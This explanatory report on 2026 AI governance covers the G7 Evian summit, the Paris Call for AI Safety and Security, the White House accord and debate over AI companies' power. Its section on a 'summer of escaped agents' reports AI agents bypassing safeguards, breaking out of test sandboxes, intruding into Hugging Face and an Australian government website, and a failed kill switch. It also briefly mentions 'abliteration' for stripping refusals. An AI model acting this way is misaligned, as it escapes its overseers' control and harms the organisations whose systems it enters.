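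The leaders asked more of AI companies in this passage than in the paragraph on frontier models. They specified who should act and what measures they should take, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all offer chatbots of the kind described. The leaders also endorsed the principles their digital ministers had agreed in May, and told ministers to report on progress by the end of the year, The Standard reports. The call sets no deadline or penalty for companies, but national laws can, and Macron said that several of the governments present had already completed legislation.

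Agreement on the online safety of minors was easier partly because it did not require the United States to share anything. The executives also had little reason to object. Exame describes the issue as a personal priority of Altman's, and Lehane said the group had discussed it over lunch.

The call may also be the source of a phrase that makes the summit's agreement on frontier AI look stronger than it was. Bitter writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to data sharing, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing "artificial intelligence models and algorithmic systems". If this referred to frontier models, it would be the summit's most important AI result and close to what Altman had requested. But Bitter does not name the statement he is quoting, and the words are not in the growth statement, which he quotes next.

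The call on minors is the most likely source, because in it the leaders promise to promote research into how digital services and AI affect young people. Researchers would need companies' data for that, and an agreed way to assess the algorithms that determine what a child sees. The leaders' call on cancer is another possible source, since it promotes the sharing of medical data. In either case, the promise would concern the effects of particular products, not whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid. The quoted phrase also omits "frontier", the term the leaders used for such models in the growth statement. It is therefore weak evidence that the G7 agreed to independent testing of frontier models.

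### What Macron announced alone

At his closing press conference, Macron went further than the agreed texts by announcing his platform for democracies. He presented it as a step beyond the Global Partnership on AI (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). He wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes without cutting democracies off from one another. He said that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work and that several leaders would also meet.

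Two people close to the discussion backed his account of a consensus, both on the record. Lehane described a "coalescing" among countries and labs around a forum for democracies, and Gomez told the Associated Press that "the consensus was we need something". But Gomez also said that people had raised a number of proposals, which suggests they agreed on the need for a body but not yet on what it should be.

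The published descriptions differ on who would lead and what role the labs would play. Macron spoke of democracies setting standards jointly and did not say that the United States would lead. Lehane said it would, and he called the standards a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. On that reading, an ally might have to accept American-led standards to keep using American models. Macron wanted national agencies to cooperate directly on security, while Hassabis proposed that the labs help support the new body.

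The Next Web reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments and that several accounts described it as a conversation rather than a negotiation. Macron's platform had no published membership, budget or terms when the summit ended. The ministers had until September to decide who would lead it, and the United States had not publicly promised to join.

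## What became of the G7's plans after the summit?

By early December 2026 the G7 had still not created a body for frontier AI. France had proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information on incidents, but the United States declined to join the other members in a statement on it. The finance ministers made more progress on a narrower task.

### A summer of escaped agents

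At Evian, the other leaders had mostly worried about losing access to American models. Over the next three months, they also had to worry about what the models did when nobody was directing them.

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI later said that its own models, which it had been using in an internal cybersecurity test, had carried out the break-in. The models had bypassed its safeguards and broken into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, according to topontiki.gr's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

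The break-in gave governments a real case of a risk they had mostly discussed as hypothetical. It also exposed a gap in the G7's existing work, because the Hiroshima code only asks developers to work towards reporting incidents. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he had raised the case with other governments and with Altman, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He was most concerned about groups of agents that break out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and do things nobody asked for.

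More cases came out in September. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that models had escaped from test environments. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government website for health insurance statistics. In another case, an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

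In an essay published in the middle of that month, Amodei asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wanted outside evaluators to have permanent access to the labs, the labs to share safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate, which went beyond the coalition of democracies he had proposed at Evian. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported his call, while Mark Zuckerberg argued that labs already had good reasons to move at a safe pace.

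Some American officials suspected a commercial motive. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the labs could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, because this could protect the few firms already at the frontier. Trump went further and called the safety warnings a "hoax" in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. But when OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns at the end of the month, he and the Speaker of the House called the labs' leaders to a meeting at the White House.

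### The September talks

Macron promised at Evian that ministers would meet in September to finish work on his platform. Le Hénanff later told the French Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to get the G7 countries to commit to a high-level group.

Solomon said on September 22 that he had spoken with his G7 counterparts that day, so the September meeting was probably then. Jiji Press describes the October meeting as the ministers' first gathering since May, perhaps because it did not count the earlier talks as a formal meeting.

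Three months after Evian, the ministers were apparently still considering more than one design for a body to evaluate models. Le Hénanff wanted a working group of G7 governments. Solomon spoke of a "technology stability board", a Canadian idea modelled on an international body for financial regulation, and said he was working with partners "to see where this lands".

### The text of 20 October

Le Hénanff hosted an online meeting of the digital ministers on 20 October, and the OECD took part. They discussed AI security and the protection of minors, and the French presidency issued a chair's statement on AI security. 春夏冬 summarises the statement from the Japanese government's provisional translation, so some wording may differ slightly from the original.

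The statement separates misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons development, from risks that come from the models themselves, such as a loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in was of the second kind, since no outside attacker was directing the agents. The declaration that all the ministers had agreed to in May said only that AI could "present certain risks" and that malicious actors could misuse it.

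The ministers also discussed what developers could do to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage, including before they release a model. The G7 had already asked developers to do this in its 2023 Hiroshima code. The newer part of the October text says that governments need a coordinated approach to understanding risks and sharing information about incidents.

For this work, the statement mostly points to existing organisations. They include an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, the international and European standards bodies, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily.

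The high-level group was one of several options for connecting the G7's four existing channels on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. The statement mentions serious and fast-moving developments that affect several fields at once. For example, if AI agents escaped from a test in one country and attacked banks in another, the finance experts might hear of it from the banks and the cybersecurity agencies from the developer. The group could bring the two together during the attack.

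The group's job is smaller than the one Le Hénanff described to the Senate. According to UA.News, she wanted it to test advanced models as well as share information about them. In 春夏冬's account of the October text, the group is meant to help the different tracks coordinate, while the existing organisations handle testing.

The verbs in the statement show how little the ministers settled:

| Subject | What the ministers did | What they still had to decide |
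|---|---|---|
| Measures before release | Discussed steps that developers could take | Which steps to require, if any |
| Information on incidents | Noted the need for a coordinated approach | Who reports to whom, and how quickly |
| Testing and standards | Called it useful to draw on existing organisations | Who tests a model, and how they get access to it |
| High-level group | "Were able to consider" it as an option | Whether to create it, and who would belong |

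Jiji Press's report uses stronger language but supports the same conclusion on testing, since it says the ministers agreed to "consider" common methods for assessing risks.

Hisayuki Fujii, Japan's internal affairs minister, offered to cooperate with the other members and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing. 春夏冬 points out that Japan gains from building on existing work, because it can bring in the Hiroshima framework as it stands. If the G7 designed a new institution, the members would first have to argue about its structure and leadership.

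France separately proposed an international platform where scientists would cooperate on the risks young people face online. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the part of the meeting on protecting minors but not the part on AI security. The governments plan further talks on launching the platform.

### Why the United States did not join

Le Hénanff explained the outcome at a Senate hearing, which *Souveraineté et emplois* (Molierac, 2026) dates to 4 November. She said the United States was unwilling "at this stage" to join a statement before finishing its own assessment. An anonymous White House official, however, complained to Politico Europe that the plan was vague and bureaucratic.

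Both explanations may be true. If Washington only needed time, it might agree to a new G7 body in later talks, once it had finished its assessment, but waiting would not help if it objected to such a body in principle.

The complaint about vagueness had some basis, because the October statement did not settle the group's membership or powers. The G7 already had four channels dealing with parts of the problem, and a fifth group could have slowed them down if its members had to refer every decision back to their ministries. But governments often agree to set up a group first and negotiate its terms afterwards, and the United States could have asked for a precise mandate as a condition of joining.

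The United States also had more at stake than the other members. Most frontier developers are American, so an international group would mainly test American models and ask American companies about their failures. A leak could expose those companies' commercial secrets or details of a dangerous capability that could help an attacker. These concerns would give the US government a reason to finish its own assessment before agreeing to share anything, though the official's reported remarks did not mention them.

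The administration had been reluctant since the spring. *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech* (Herrero, 2026) reported that, before the ministers' meeting in May, French officials said the United States would not discuss regulating "industry players" in the G7. Le Hénanff therefore aimed only for the members to recognise that they needed to discuss AI security. She said afterwards that Washington had accepted this, although it had not at the start, according to *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (Boursorama, 2026), an AFP report. The May declaration also promised an "innovation-friendly" approach to the risks. In October France was asking for much more than the United States had accepted in May.

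American officials and executives had also been making a broader case against regulation. At an innovation summit in early September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, asked Musk what foreign governments should do about new technology. Musk recommended an environment "relatively free of regulation" and complained that in the EU new things were "generally default illegal" (Axios, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was in the audience with officials from France, Germany and Italy. Musk's support for Amodei's slowdown later that month was consistent with this advice if he expected the labs to slow down voluntarily. So the labs' September appeals did not commit all of them to anything like the French plan.

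The United States pursued its own approach through the Super Intelligence Force. Trump had begun saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in his UN speech and told federal agencies to do the same. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head the new force. The White House official described it to Politico Europe as a partnership between government and industry to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

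A national body of this kind can deal directly with the American developers and act without the consent of seven other parties. But the official described no role for allies. If an American model attacked a hospital in another country, that country's government would depend on the company or on Washington to tell it what had happened.

Le Hénanff said France regretted the American decision and would continue "as Europeans", using INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI, and Inria, a public research institute for computing. Von der Leyen had already said that Europe would work with Canada and others on model evaluation and early warnings. These institutes can develop tests and share results without American permission, but they still need access to the models, which can take a long time to get, as ENISA found with Mythos.

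The disagreement continued at the G7 foreign ministers' meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November. France had put AI safety on the programme and wanted to reconcile innovation with the safe development of advanced models. Rubio wrote on arrival that the United States would promote an innovation agenda "to secure the future of superintelligence", according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com. (On the first day of that meeting, Macron also brought governments and companies together remotely for the Paris Call, which did not need the agreement of every G7 member.)

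### What the finance ministers did

The finance ministers' deputies worked on a plan for tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined crisis. The ministers and central bank governors approved the plan in Bangkok while attending the IMF's annual meeting. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced it on 15 October.

*G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, includes a Japanese official's account of how the exercises would work. Finance ministries and central banks will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks to test their existing procedures, then revise their manuals. Private banks may take part, depending on the scenario. An exercise might reveal, for instance, that two central banks expect each other to warn the same payment company.

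The exercises are a practical response to one part of the leaders' request at Evian. They do not cover productivity or labour markets, which the leaders had also asked finance officials to discuss. They also will not test frontier models, so governments may rehearse an attack without learning whether a new model could carry it out.

The finance ministers approved their plan only five days before the digital ministers failed to agree on a joint text. The finance ministers had several advantages: their cyber experts already met regularly, the exercises needed no new institution, and no company had to reveal anything about its models. American participation suggests that the administration was willing to cooperate with allies on frontier AI when the task was narrow and an existing group could do it. This is more consistent with the White House's stated objection to new bureaucracy than with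 a general refusal to work through the G7.

### December and the American presidency

Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks on the high-level group in December. No agreement appears to have followed by early December. France had little time left, as the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, according to AFP and ixbt.com.

The timing favoured Washington, which had declined the group. If the members did not create it before the end of December, its supporters would have to ask Washington to put it on the agenda. They could still raise it in working groups, but France would no longer be able to call the ministers together or draft the chair's statement.

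The G7's work on frontier models could continue when the United States takes over the group's presidency in 2027. Washington could propose the kind of US-led forum on safety standards that OpenAI's Lehane had described at Evian, and decide how much to involve the Super Intelligence Force.

Britain was already preparing to use a different forum, the G20. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to build a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation during Britain's presidency in 2027, and planned to present his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such a coalition could start without the United States, but it would have the same difficulty getting access to American models as the French and European institutes.

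## What did AI companies agree with governments outside the G7 in late 2026?

In late 2026 AI companies reached two agreements with governments, neither of which needed the consent of every G7 member. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September, and ten signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with at least six governments. Both agreements are voluntary. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, while Google, Meta and xAI signed only the accord with Trump.

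### The Security Council and the White House accord

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council and warned it of the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic had sent a co-founder to the Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, but this time the two chief executives came. Briefers have no vote, and a briefing does not commit the companies or the Council's members to anything.

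The Council was still an unusual audience for them, because China and Russia are permanent members. Neither country took part in the Evian lunch or signed the Paris Call. Earlier that month, Amodei had written that democratic and authoritarian governments should coordinate on AI, and the Council is one of the few places where an executive can address both at once.

In September, two days before the briefing, leaders from more than 20 countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign. In November, the Paris Call listed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" among the efforts that had prepared the way for it. This is probably the same appeal, in which case France credited a text it had not signed.

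The White House accord followed on 29 September, signed by Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers a company's internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The Associated Press said the companies had agreed to "self-police" their work. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. He also said he would name someone to oversee it.

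An outside auditor could improve on the Hiroshima reports, which nobody checks. How much would depend on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the findings. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets what those auditors must examine and punishes them if they hide what they find. An auditor under a voluntary accord has only the powers the company grants.

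Meta and xAI both signed the accord at the White House, although they never answered the G7's Hiroshima questionnaire. They may have found it harder to refuse their own president than to ignore an OECD questionnaire. They may also have preferred an accord with no legal force to the mandatory rules that OpenAI and others had begun to ask for.

### Who signed the Paris Call

Macron held the meeting on 9 November at the Élysée Palace, with many of the roughly 50 participants joining by video. According to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part. So did Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The executives included Altman, Amodei, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft.

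The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has these signatories:

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia, Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |

LawZero is the safety organisation of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Ifri is a French institute for international relations. Some reports mention seven companies instead of ten. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, executives from seven companies took part in the meeting, so at least three companies signed without sending anyone.

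Sources disagree on how many governments signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the six in other reports, and leaves out Sakana AI. The nine are the eight governments whose leaders joined the meeting plus France, so the Dutch ministry may have copied a list of participants or expected signatories. The Dutch page went up on the morning of 10 November. That evening, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) still reported six countries and ten companies, and BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, gives the same figures. Six therefore seems the more reliable count, though the Call is open to new signatories and the other three may have joined later.

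The wording differs between official copies too. The French and Dutch versions say that the world urgently needs results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out "verification". The word appears nowhere else in the text, so the omission changes nobody's duties, but it is the word a government wary of inspections would most likely remove.

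On the shorter list, France and Canada are the only G7 governments that signed. That is a poor result for France, which had found five other members willing to make a joint statement on frontier AI in October. Germany and Italy were not among the participants that the Élysée announced. Eight of the ten companies that signed come from countries that are not on the Canadian list of governments. Four of these companies are American, and the others are Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (Britain).

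This does not show that the companies were defying anyone. The United States sent its treasury secretary to the meeting, and there is no sign that it asked American companies to stay away. Huawei had similarly signed the earlier Paris Call on cyberspace, although China had not.

### Who took part but stayed out

The American absence fits the administration's refusal to join the G7 statement in October. Bessent's presence shows that Washington wanted to follow the talks.

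Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, hinted at her reasons. According to Libnanews (2026), she supported more exchanges between countries on assessing risk and offered the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The Paris Call asks its signatories to work towards a common framework, so a government that wants to keep its own approach might reasonably help with the technical work without signing the declaration.

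Britain's absence from the 2026 Call is harder to explain. It had refused to sign the statement of the 2025 Paris summit because it thought the text did too little on national security and global governance. Neither complaint fits the Call, which is mostly about dangerous capabilities and who should watch for them. Libnanews reports that Andy Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's help at the meeting. He may have wanted to avoid commitments that could limit the coalition he hoped to build through the G20.

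Google and Meta are the most important companies missing from the list. Both had attended the Evian lunch, made commitments in Seoul and signed the White House accord. Google had also reported to the OECD on its conduct, so a general dislike of voluntary schemes cannot explain its decision not to join. Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and all Chinese developers are also missing.

Their absence matters more than the number of signatories, ten, suggests. The Call's most specific duties fall on "developers of frontier models", and several signatories, such as Synthesia and Hugging Face, do not develop such models. In practice the duties apply mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps to Microsoft and Mistral.

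### A common way to test models

The signatories agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It is meant to use shared technical standards, tools and methods that keep pace with advances in the models. The priorities are the misuse of models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of models that act with growing autonomy or against their developers' intentions.

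The Call says the framework should build on existing organisations, and no new one was created for this purpose. It recognises the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which could help make test results comparable between countries. The digital ministers' October statement had also pointed to existing networks. The Call does not set a date for finishing the framework.

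The signatories made a more concrete promise to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. The repository could include risk assessments, stress test results, and the methods testers use to try to make a model misbehave. If the signatories do this, they would fix one of the main faults of the Hiroshima reports, which seldom give test scores.

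The Call does not say who decides which findings are "non-sensitive". A result showing that a model can help break into a bank is among the most useful for other governments, but it is also among the most dangerous to publish and may embarrass the developer. A company could withhold such a result to prevent harm or to protect its reputation, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

### What developers promised

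Developers of frontier models commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The leading companies already publish such reports when they release a model, so the Call adds little to what they do now.

The promise on outside testing is weaker than some headlines suggest. Developers will support evaluations by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can therefore keep its current testing arrangements, and presumably can still decline some outside tests if it does so now. The clause would not clearly have required Anthropic to let the British institute examine Mythos 5.1 before its release.

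The Call is more definite about shutting models down. Developers commit to put in place mechanisms that can stop a model's operation, and these must cover training and internal use as well as products. The commitment reflects two failures over the summer, when agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face and a kill switch failed in another case. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the Call.

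But the Call only commits developers to having a shutdown mechanism. It does not say when a company must use it, or give governments the right to demand its use. BetaKit goes further than the text when it writes that the firms have committed to shutting down their systems "when things go awry". The Seoul commitments were stricter on this point, because each company promised to stop at a level of risk it had set in advance.

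The shutdown duty also applies only to operations "within their control". A company that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off the copies that other people run. A separate clause of the Call covers these open models. In it, developers acknowledge that open models benefit research and safety, and that there is a danger of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. The clause imposes no duty, perhaps because Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face depend on open models and would have been reluctant to accept one.

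The last promises concern the companies' own management. Developers recognise that they need continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for unexpected abilities, rigorous internal testing and reporting lines that protect their researchers. They are "committed to working on" a governance structure with clear responsibilities, enough resources and independent oversight, so a company that has started a review could say that it is complying.

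### What governments promised

The governments took on fewer specific duties than the companies did, but they committed to offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without losing their jobs or facing legal action. These channels could be important because AI company staff are often the first to know that a test went wrong, and a regulator abroad may have no other way to find out.

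Reports to a Finnish or Dutch channel would mostly come from people who work in those countries, however, while most staff of the leading developers work in the United States. The Call does not change American law or employment contracts, and whether an engineer in San Francisco could safely write to a French authority would depend on both.

The governments only "recognize the need" for liability laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The Call justifies such laws as a way to protect the people harmed and give AI companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict, because a low limit on what a company might have to pay gives it certainty but could leave victims without full compensation. The Call leaves national parliaments to decide how to weigh the two.

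Another clause, which could turn out to be the strongest, commits all the signatories to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under the supervision of those authorities and with independent evaluation. Companies already have to comply where such standards are law, as in France, Finland and the Netherlands, where the EU's AI Act applies to the most capable models. In a country without such standards, the clause adds little until the government sets or recognises some.

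### Alerts about incidents

The third part of the Call is about early warning. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" to prevent one failure from setting off others, and say they are committed to sharing information. They are more cautious in the detailed sentence that follows, where they recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

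Press accounts made the Call sound firmer than its text. ABC Color, summarising the Élysée's communiqué, wrote that the signatories had committed themselves to strengthening early warning and would study a specific mechanism for international cooperation. The description of studying a mechanism is fair, but the Call does not specify what a company should report, to whom or by when.

In the Australian case from that summer, about three months passed between an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government website and the prime minister's disclosure of it. The Paris Call sets no deadline for reporting such an intrusion, so it provides no basis for judging whether OpenAI or anyone else reported it late. Australia is not a signatory, and the text does not specify whether governments outside the group would receive a warning about an attack on their own systems.

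The clause does usefully cover "precursor signals" as well as incidents. A model that tries to escape during a test and fails would count as one. Near misses like this are common enough to learn from and cause no damage that a company would need to defend in court, which is why aviation regulators collect them. The July and September disclosures suggest that the AI companies would have had plenty to report.

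### Was it the first?

Sixteen AI companies had already made commitments in Seoul in 2024 on the risks of the most advanced models. They included Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, half of the companies that later signed the Call in Paris. ABC Color reports that the Élysée presented the Call as the first text to bring together AI companies' commitments in support of an international, coordinated response to those risks. That claim is wrong if taken at face value, and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) itself names the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork.

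More narrowly, the Paris Call may be the first international declaration on frontier models that heads of government and AI companies signed together. In Seoul, the companies signed their own text while governments adopted a different one. Governments and companies had signed the same document before, as in the calls of 2018 and 2019, but those dealt with cyberspace and terrorist content. The White House accord involved only one government.

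The benefit of the joint form is less clear. It puts both sides' duties in one place, which makes it easier to ask whether each has done its part. But the companies' duties are vaguer than in Seoul, where outsiders could check which companies had met the deadline for safety frameworks. Nobody could check most of the Paris Call that way.

### Does the Call lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, said the Call "lacks teeth". Stanciuc also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The Call's text names no capability that a model must not have and no level of danger at which training must stop. Libnanews adds that the Élysée's communiqué includes neither a timetable nor sanctions, and BetaKit doubts that the commitments can work without the United States and China.

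The Paris Call does lack penalties, as the objection says, but its lack of deadlines may be a worse fault. The Seoul commitments had no penalties either, and they still led some companies to publish safety frameworks. The Paris Call could have had the same effect, without limiting the companies' freedom, by setting a date for the repository or a number of days for reporting an incident.

In an interview with the newspaper Les Echos on the day of the meeting, Macron said that "we are creating the beginning of a regulation of frontier AI". He said France would push for European rules and then press the Americans, the Canadians and others to do the same, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). On this view, the Call is a first step, and penalties would come later, in law. This is the best available defence of the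 text, though Macron was not responding to CeSIA. He was less careful in his post after the meeting, where he wrote that he had obtained commitments "from all" on the three priorities, although the United States had taken part and signed nothing.

### The accord and the Call side by side

The two agreements differ more in who can check a company than in what happens if it fails.

| | White House accord | Paris Call |
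|---|---|---|
| What a company must do | Have internal controls and a board committee | Disclose capabilities and known risks, be able to shut models down, and work on its governance |
| Who checks | An external auditor | National authorities, plus independent evaluators "as appropriate" |
| Who oversees the agreement | Someone of Trump's choosing | Nobody |
| What follows a breach | No legal penalty | No penalty, unless the company has also broken a national law |

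Compliance with the accord is easier to check because it names specific things, such as a board committee and an auditor. Anyone can ask Meta whether it has them, but it would be much harder to tell whether OpenAI is "working on" independent oversight, as the Call requires. However, a company that only has to show it has a committee may not make sure the committee does anything.

The Call covers matters that an audit inside a company does not settle, such as whether results from French and Canadian laboratories can be compared and whether governments hear about each other's incidents. The allies had been trying to raise these same matters in the G7. The Call's weakness is that it does not include the government with authority over most frontier developers.

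The government behind the accord has that authority. Although the text has no legal force, a company that broke its commitments to the White House would face an administration that had cut off two of Anthropic's models by letter in June. A breach of the Paris Call would bring criticism from France and Canada, and the EU might use it to argue for stricter rules. Companies may therefore follow the accord more closely than the Paris Call, at least on the points Trump cares about, though this would do little to help an ally if he cared more about speed than about the ally's hospitals.

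Anthropic and OpenAI can comply with both, since nothing in the Call conflicts with having an auditor or a board committee. An auditor's report could serve as the "independent third-party evaluation" that the Call mentions, if the company let foreign governments read it.

### A charter on children, and the European Union

On 10 November, the day after the Call, OpenAI and Anthropic also backed a non-binding charter on AI and children at the Paris Peace Forum. Its supporters commit to making a high level of safety and privacy part of their products from the start and by default, and to adapting those products to the stages of a child's development, according to Boursorama's *IA générative* (2026), an AFP report. The charter rules out tools that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it provides for an independent research programme on how AI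 affects young users.

At Evian, the G7 leaders had asked chatbot providers for safe default settings, and two of the main providers agreed to something close to that in the charter. The charter came out alongside a report to Macron by nine experts, who had held 55 hearings. They were concerned about emotional dependence on chatbots, flattery, and a "cognitive weakening" in children who hand over tasks before learning to do them. Raphaël Gaillard, a professor of psychiatry who co-chaired the group, said that people do not acquire the skills they delegate.

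Macron told Les Echos that the companies would accept "the principle" of an audit and certification before a model reaches children. That would be a bigger concession than anything in the Paris Call, where developers accept outside testing only as appropriate. Accepting the principle leaves open who would certify a model and whether a company could release one that had failed. The Élysée said the charter was meant to inform national and European legislation, which would have to settle those questions.

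The European Union had little visible role. The Élysée's list of participants on 9 November included no EU official, and dpa-AFX asked in a subheading whether Macron was bypassing the EU. He may have found it quicker to gather willing leaders than to agree a position with 26 other governments. But France cannot adopt the European rules he promised without those governments, and only three EU countries signed the Call.

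## How much power do AI companies have over governments?

AI companies have much more power over foreign governments that depend on them than over the United States government, which can cut off their products by sending a letter. Their influence on policy is harder to measure. They know things about their models that officials need to know, and they spend more on lobbying than they used to, but there is little direct evidence that they have captured their regulators.

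### The technopolar thesis

The best-known argument that companies have this kind of power comes from Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. In his 2021 essay *The Technopolar Moment*, Bremmer wrote that states had been the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years, but that a handful of large technology companies had begun to rival them. He calls a world in which some of the powers are companies "technopolar", by analogy with "unipolar" and "bipolar", the terms for a world with one or two dominant powers. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, a video about the essay, he added that he had never thought of oil companies or banks in this way.

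*Technopolarity* (Eurasia Group, 2023) gives two reasons for treating technology companies differently. They dominate digital space, where people spend more and more of their lives, and set rules there much as governments do on their territory. They also supply a growing share of the infrastructure that governments need, such as cloud computing and satellite links.

Bremmer's best example is from the war in Ukraine. In early 2022 Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellite terminals. Months later Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, and he refused because he feared escalation. Bremmer writes in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that even the Pentagon could not change his mind. If that account is right, Musk controlled a service that a state at war could not quickly replace, and he refused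 that state's request without obvious consequences for himself.

The argument that AI companies have power over governments rests on the companies' money and knowledge. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares roughly $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The companies also have the ability to build the models and most of the knowledge of their weaknesses. Segal concludes that they are geopolitical actors in their own right. He warns that they could cut off a weaker state during a dispute over taxes or content rules, though he gives no case of an AI developer doing so.

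The Evian lunch made the thesis more popular. Axios called the companies the equivalent of nation-states, and a Brookings commentary (2026) called their executives the "sovereigns of artificial intelligence". Behram made a more careful comparison with the United Arab Emirates, another guest at the summit. In Behram's reading, the G7 invited both because it needed energy from one and frontier technology from the other, which its members could not provide alone. But the Emirates had just left OPEC and could pump as much oil as they liked, while Anthropic could not sell its newest models that week.

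### Companies as subjects of a state

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied to Bremmer in 2021 that states would win. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints the core of his argument. Walt argues that companies have privileges such as limited liability because governments grant them, and that only states can legitimately use force. In his account, people turn to their government in an emergency, not to the head of Apple. He also points to the Chinese company Huawei, which suddenly could not buy the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales.

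The June 2026 order supports Walt's argument better than his own example, which involved a foreign company. Washington restricted an American company's product, and the company obeyed at once.

Bremmer revised the thesis in 2025, writing that governments had used export bans and industrial subsidies to take back much of the control they had given up, and that China had completely subjected its technology sector to the state. Companies close to the US government, such as Microsoft and Palantir, were thriving, while those that relied on open markets were struggling. He now worried that companies and the state were merging. Musk had spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and had then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Bremmer described the result as a hybrid order in which technology companies were very powerful in the United States but firmly under state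 control in China.

Others describe the same merger but with the state in control. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* argues that governments are capturing the companies whose technology has become critical to them. A column in the Oman Observer, *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* (2026), describes one path to nationalisation in all but name and another to a de facto corporate takeover of government.

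Walt shows that a state can overrule its companies, but it may not want to. In *How technology is reshaping the world order*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2026) points out that governments hesitate to restrain these companies because they need them for economic growth and national security. A company has some power over its home government as long as officials believe that harming the company would harm the country. Bremmer conceded a related point in GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, calling the companies' takeover of state functions "to some extent a policy choice".

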